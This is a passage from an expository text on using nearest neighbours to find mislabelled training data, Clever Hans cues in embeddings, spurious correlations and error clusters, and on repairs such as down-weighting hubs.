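Rajani and colleagues also tested whether neighbours reveal wrong labels. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 training pairs and trained BERT on the result. For each pair in a separate set, they compared BERT's answer with the label of the nearest training pair. If the two differed, they flagged that training pair as possibly mislabelled.

The method found 73% of the wrong labels. It flagged about 145 pairs, of which about 122 (84%) were mislabelled. The comparison method checked the pairs on which BERT had the highest training loss. Someone using it would have had to check about 65% of the training data, or over 1,000 pairs, to find as many wrong labels.

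This is a large saving, but random mistakes are the easiest kind to find, because a mislabelled pair is likely to have correctly labelled pairs around it. If one annotator misunderstood the instructions and mislabelled every sentence about sport, the neighbours would share the same wrong labels and BERT would learn the mistake. The method also can't flag an antihub, since it checks only training pairs that are the nearest neighbour of another pair.

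Shapley values rank the stored cases instead of listing suspect ones. A developer computes each case's share of the credit for many queries with known labels, averages the shares and checks the cases with the lowest averages first. If the clerk enters A as "under", A's share for the 70 kg drinker falls from 0.217 to −0.117. But C, which is correctly labelled, also has a share of −0.117. The developer has to average over many queries because a single query can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that differs from the query's.

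In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou tested this on spam emails and two sets of images in which they had flipped some of the labels. They found the flipped labels sooner when they started with the cases with the lowest Shapley values than when they checked cases at random or by leave-one-out value. They used models other than k-NN, but the fast calculation of Jia and colleagues makes the ranking practical for k-NN on large datasets. Wang, Mittal and Jia found that weighting the neighbours' votes by distance usually improves the ranking.

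The ranking is only as reliable as the query labels. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of test-set labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. A stored case that repeats an error in the test set would be credited with a correct prediction.

### Cues hidden in the distance

Correct labels and plenty of cases don't help if the distance function responds to the wrong thing. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults in embedding networks and anomaly-detection models. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language.

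They combined chest X-rays from two sources. One supplied 2,597 images of people without COVID-19. The other, a public collection on GitHub, supplied 342 images of people with the disease and 193 of people without it. A classifier that used embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a network for medical images, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every test image from the first source correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the people without it.

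Relevance maps of image pairs, made with the BiLRP method, suggested that two X-rays of people with COVID-19 had similar embeddings because both images had text printed on them. The similarity was correct in the sense that both people had the disease, but it did not come from the lungs.

The 40% is ten mistakes out of only 25 healthy GitHub images in the test set. The developers could also have found the problem by comparing accuracy on the two sources, but the maps work even if nobody has recorded where each image came from.

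Kauffmann and colleagues got firmer evidence from photographs of trucks by manipulating the cue. Maps for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, showed that its embeddings of two garbage truck photographs were similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When they put the logo on every photograph, the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of the network that responded most to text. Accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original photographs did not fall.

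Neither classifier was k-NN, but a k-NN model using the same embeddings would have the same fault. Their anomaly detector is closer to k-NN. It compares a photograph of a factory product with stored photographs of defect-free products. Its score is a soft version of the squared distance to the nearest ones, and a high score means a defect is likely.

On five products, the detector had an F1 score of 0.92. Kauffmann and colleagues then shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths fine detail. The F1 score fell to 0.80 and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although nobody would expect this change to hide a defect.

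There was already a warning sign in the relevance maps, where most of the score came from pixels at the defect but a noticeable part came from the background. When the researchers split the score by level of detail in the image, they traced the background's share mainly to very fine detail, which the new software removed. Some of the loss may also come from the cut-off for calling something a defect, since smoothing lowered the scores of all the images.

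| Detector | F1, original software | F1, new software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Squared differences, images blurred first | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Unsquared differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Differences to the fourth power | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Unsquared differences did worst because they give more weight than squared differences do to many tiny differences across the background. They had scored slightly better than squared differences on the original images, so a developer who chose the distance measure by accuracy would have picked the most fragile of the three. Blurring the images first removed the cue and prevented nearly all of the loss.

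Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such faults more to the design of the models than to the data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reached the same conclusion and reduced the problem by combining several different detectors. If this is right, collecting more photographs of defect-free products would not have helped much here.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In both the colour and X-ray examples, somebody looked at an explanation and recognised a cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works when people have not been told what to look for.

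The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some of the training data, one class always came with an artificial cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They then compared explanations of flawed and normal networks, using heat maps, scores for named concepts, and training images ranked by influence functions.

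When the researchers knew the cue and chose a test image that contained it, the ranking for a flawed network included more training images with the cue. With test images that lacked the cue, a statistical test could not distinguish the flawed network's rankings from a normal network's. The statistical test was crude because it compared only how many of the top-ranked images belonged to the right class, not what they showed.

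The experiment with people is more telling. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network that identified dog breeds. Some were warned about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings:

| What people saw | Normal, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Normal, warning | Flawed, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
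| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Influential training images made people who had not been warned more sceptical of both the normal network and the flawed one, so the images did not help them tell the two apart. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the rating of the flawed network, but only to the middle of the scale. People clearly rejected the flawed network only when they had both a warning and concept scores, one of which named the cue.

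Influence functions do not select the same images as a nearest-neighbour search, and a k-NN model bases its answer on the neighbours. Starting from an error should also help, since an input misclassified because of a cue usually contains that cue. But if every test image with a hospital tag also has the label that the tag predicts, the tag causes no errors, and the developer has no error to start from. The errors begin when images arrive from another hospital. Invisible cues are also a problem, because few people would notice that five neighbours have slightly blurred backgrounds.

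Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain the necessary information, even if people can't see it. They replaced the person with a second model, which learned to tell from an explanation whether it came from a flawed network. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes and kept 30 of each for the test, in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

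| Cue | Influential examples | Heat maps | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small square | 88.7% | 79.9% | 71.5% |
| Stripe | 88.1% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise | 79.5% | 71.7% | 74.4% |

Influential examples did best for all three cues. They were right 71% to 86% of the time even for images that had no cue and came from a class unrelated to the cue. Adebayo and colleagues found influential examples least useful for images of this kind.

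This shows that the explanations contain some information, but it does less to solve the practical problem. The second model was trained on 140 networks labelled as flawed or normal, and the flawed ones all relied on the cue that it was later tested on. A developer who has only one network and doesn't suspect a flaw has no such training set.

### Grouping errors automatically

Software can also search for patterns without starting from a particular error. It places labelled test examples in an embedding, groups those that lie close together and reports the groups where the model is often wrong. A person then looks at each group and tries to say what its members have in common.

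*Domino*, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups examples with similar embeddings, true labels and model predictions. They tested it in 1,235 settings where they knew which group the model handled badly. Domino identified that group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Even a correct group is useful only if a person can interpret it. In 2023 Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups produced by two such methods and asked what the model was getting wrong. The groups helped more than a simple baseline, but people struggled to form a hypothesis from a set of images. The images in a group, like those in any list of neighbours, can be alike in several ways.

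Groups can also have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of examples, and the software forms 100 groups of 20 without regard to the errors. About four of the groups will have an error rate of 25% or more by luck. A person who studies one of them will probably find something its members share. They can test the pattern by stating it in words, collecting fresh examples that fit it and counting the errors again.

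These methods also depend on the embedding they use to form the groups. An embedding that ignores fine detail in an image would scatter the missed factory defects among many groups, because it would not capture what the defects have in common.

### Repairs and their side effects

Correcting a wrong label is the safest repair, if someone checks the original record. Automatic deletion is riskier. Wilson's editing rule removed three correct cases from the drink-drive data, and deleting hubs can also remove correct cases.

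Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that were most often neighbours of other pairs, and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by an average of 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. The result suggests that training examples that are often neighbours matter more than average to a neural network, even though neighbours don't vote on its predictions. Radovanović and colleagues found something similar for support vector machines, whose accuracy fell further after they removed bad hubs than after they removed random cases. Bad hubs often lie near the boundary between classes, and an SVM uses the cases there to place the boundary.

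For k-NN, they kept the bad hubs and reduced their votes. Each case's vote is multiplied by

$$w = e^{-h}, \qquad h = \frac{\text{bad occurrences} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A case with an average number of bad occurrences keeps a full vote, while one two standard deviations above the average gets 0.14 of a vote. This raised accuracy on six datasets, which were chosen because neighbours in them often disagreed.

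Other methods change the distances. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides these methods into centring, which spreads the data more evenly around the middle, and scaling, which corrects each similarity for how close the points generally are to others. Scaling works better for searches that match images with text. Either method changes what an explanation has to include, because the raw distances no longer determine which cases are nearest. Radovanović and colleagues found that reducing the number of features didn't remove hubs until so few features were left that useful information was probably lost too.

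A developer can also leave a neural network unchanged and use k-NN only where the network is unsure. Rajani and colleagues used k-NN when the network's confidence fell below a threshold. This raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, from 44.4% to 47.9% on a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs.

Another test was designed to catch models that rely on superficial overlap between sentences. BERT alone was right on only 18.2% of one type of non-entailment pair in this test. Adding k-NN raised this to 24.6% and did not lower accuracy on the other two types. But accuracy on the whole test stayed at 52.4%, so the model must have lost about as many correct answers on the entailment pairs as it gained on the non-entailment pairs.
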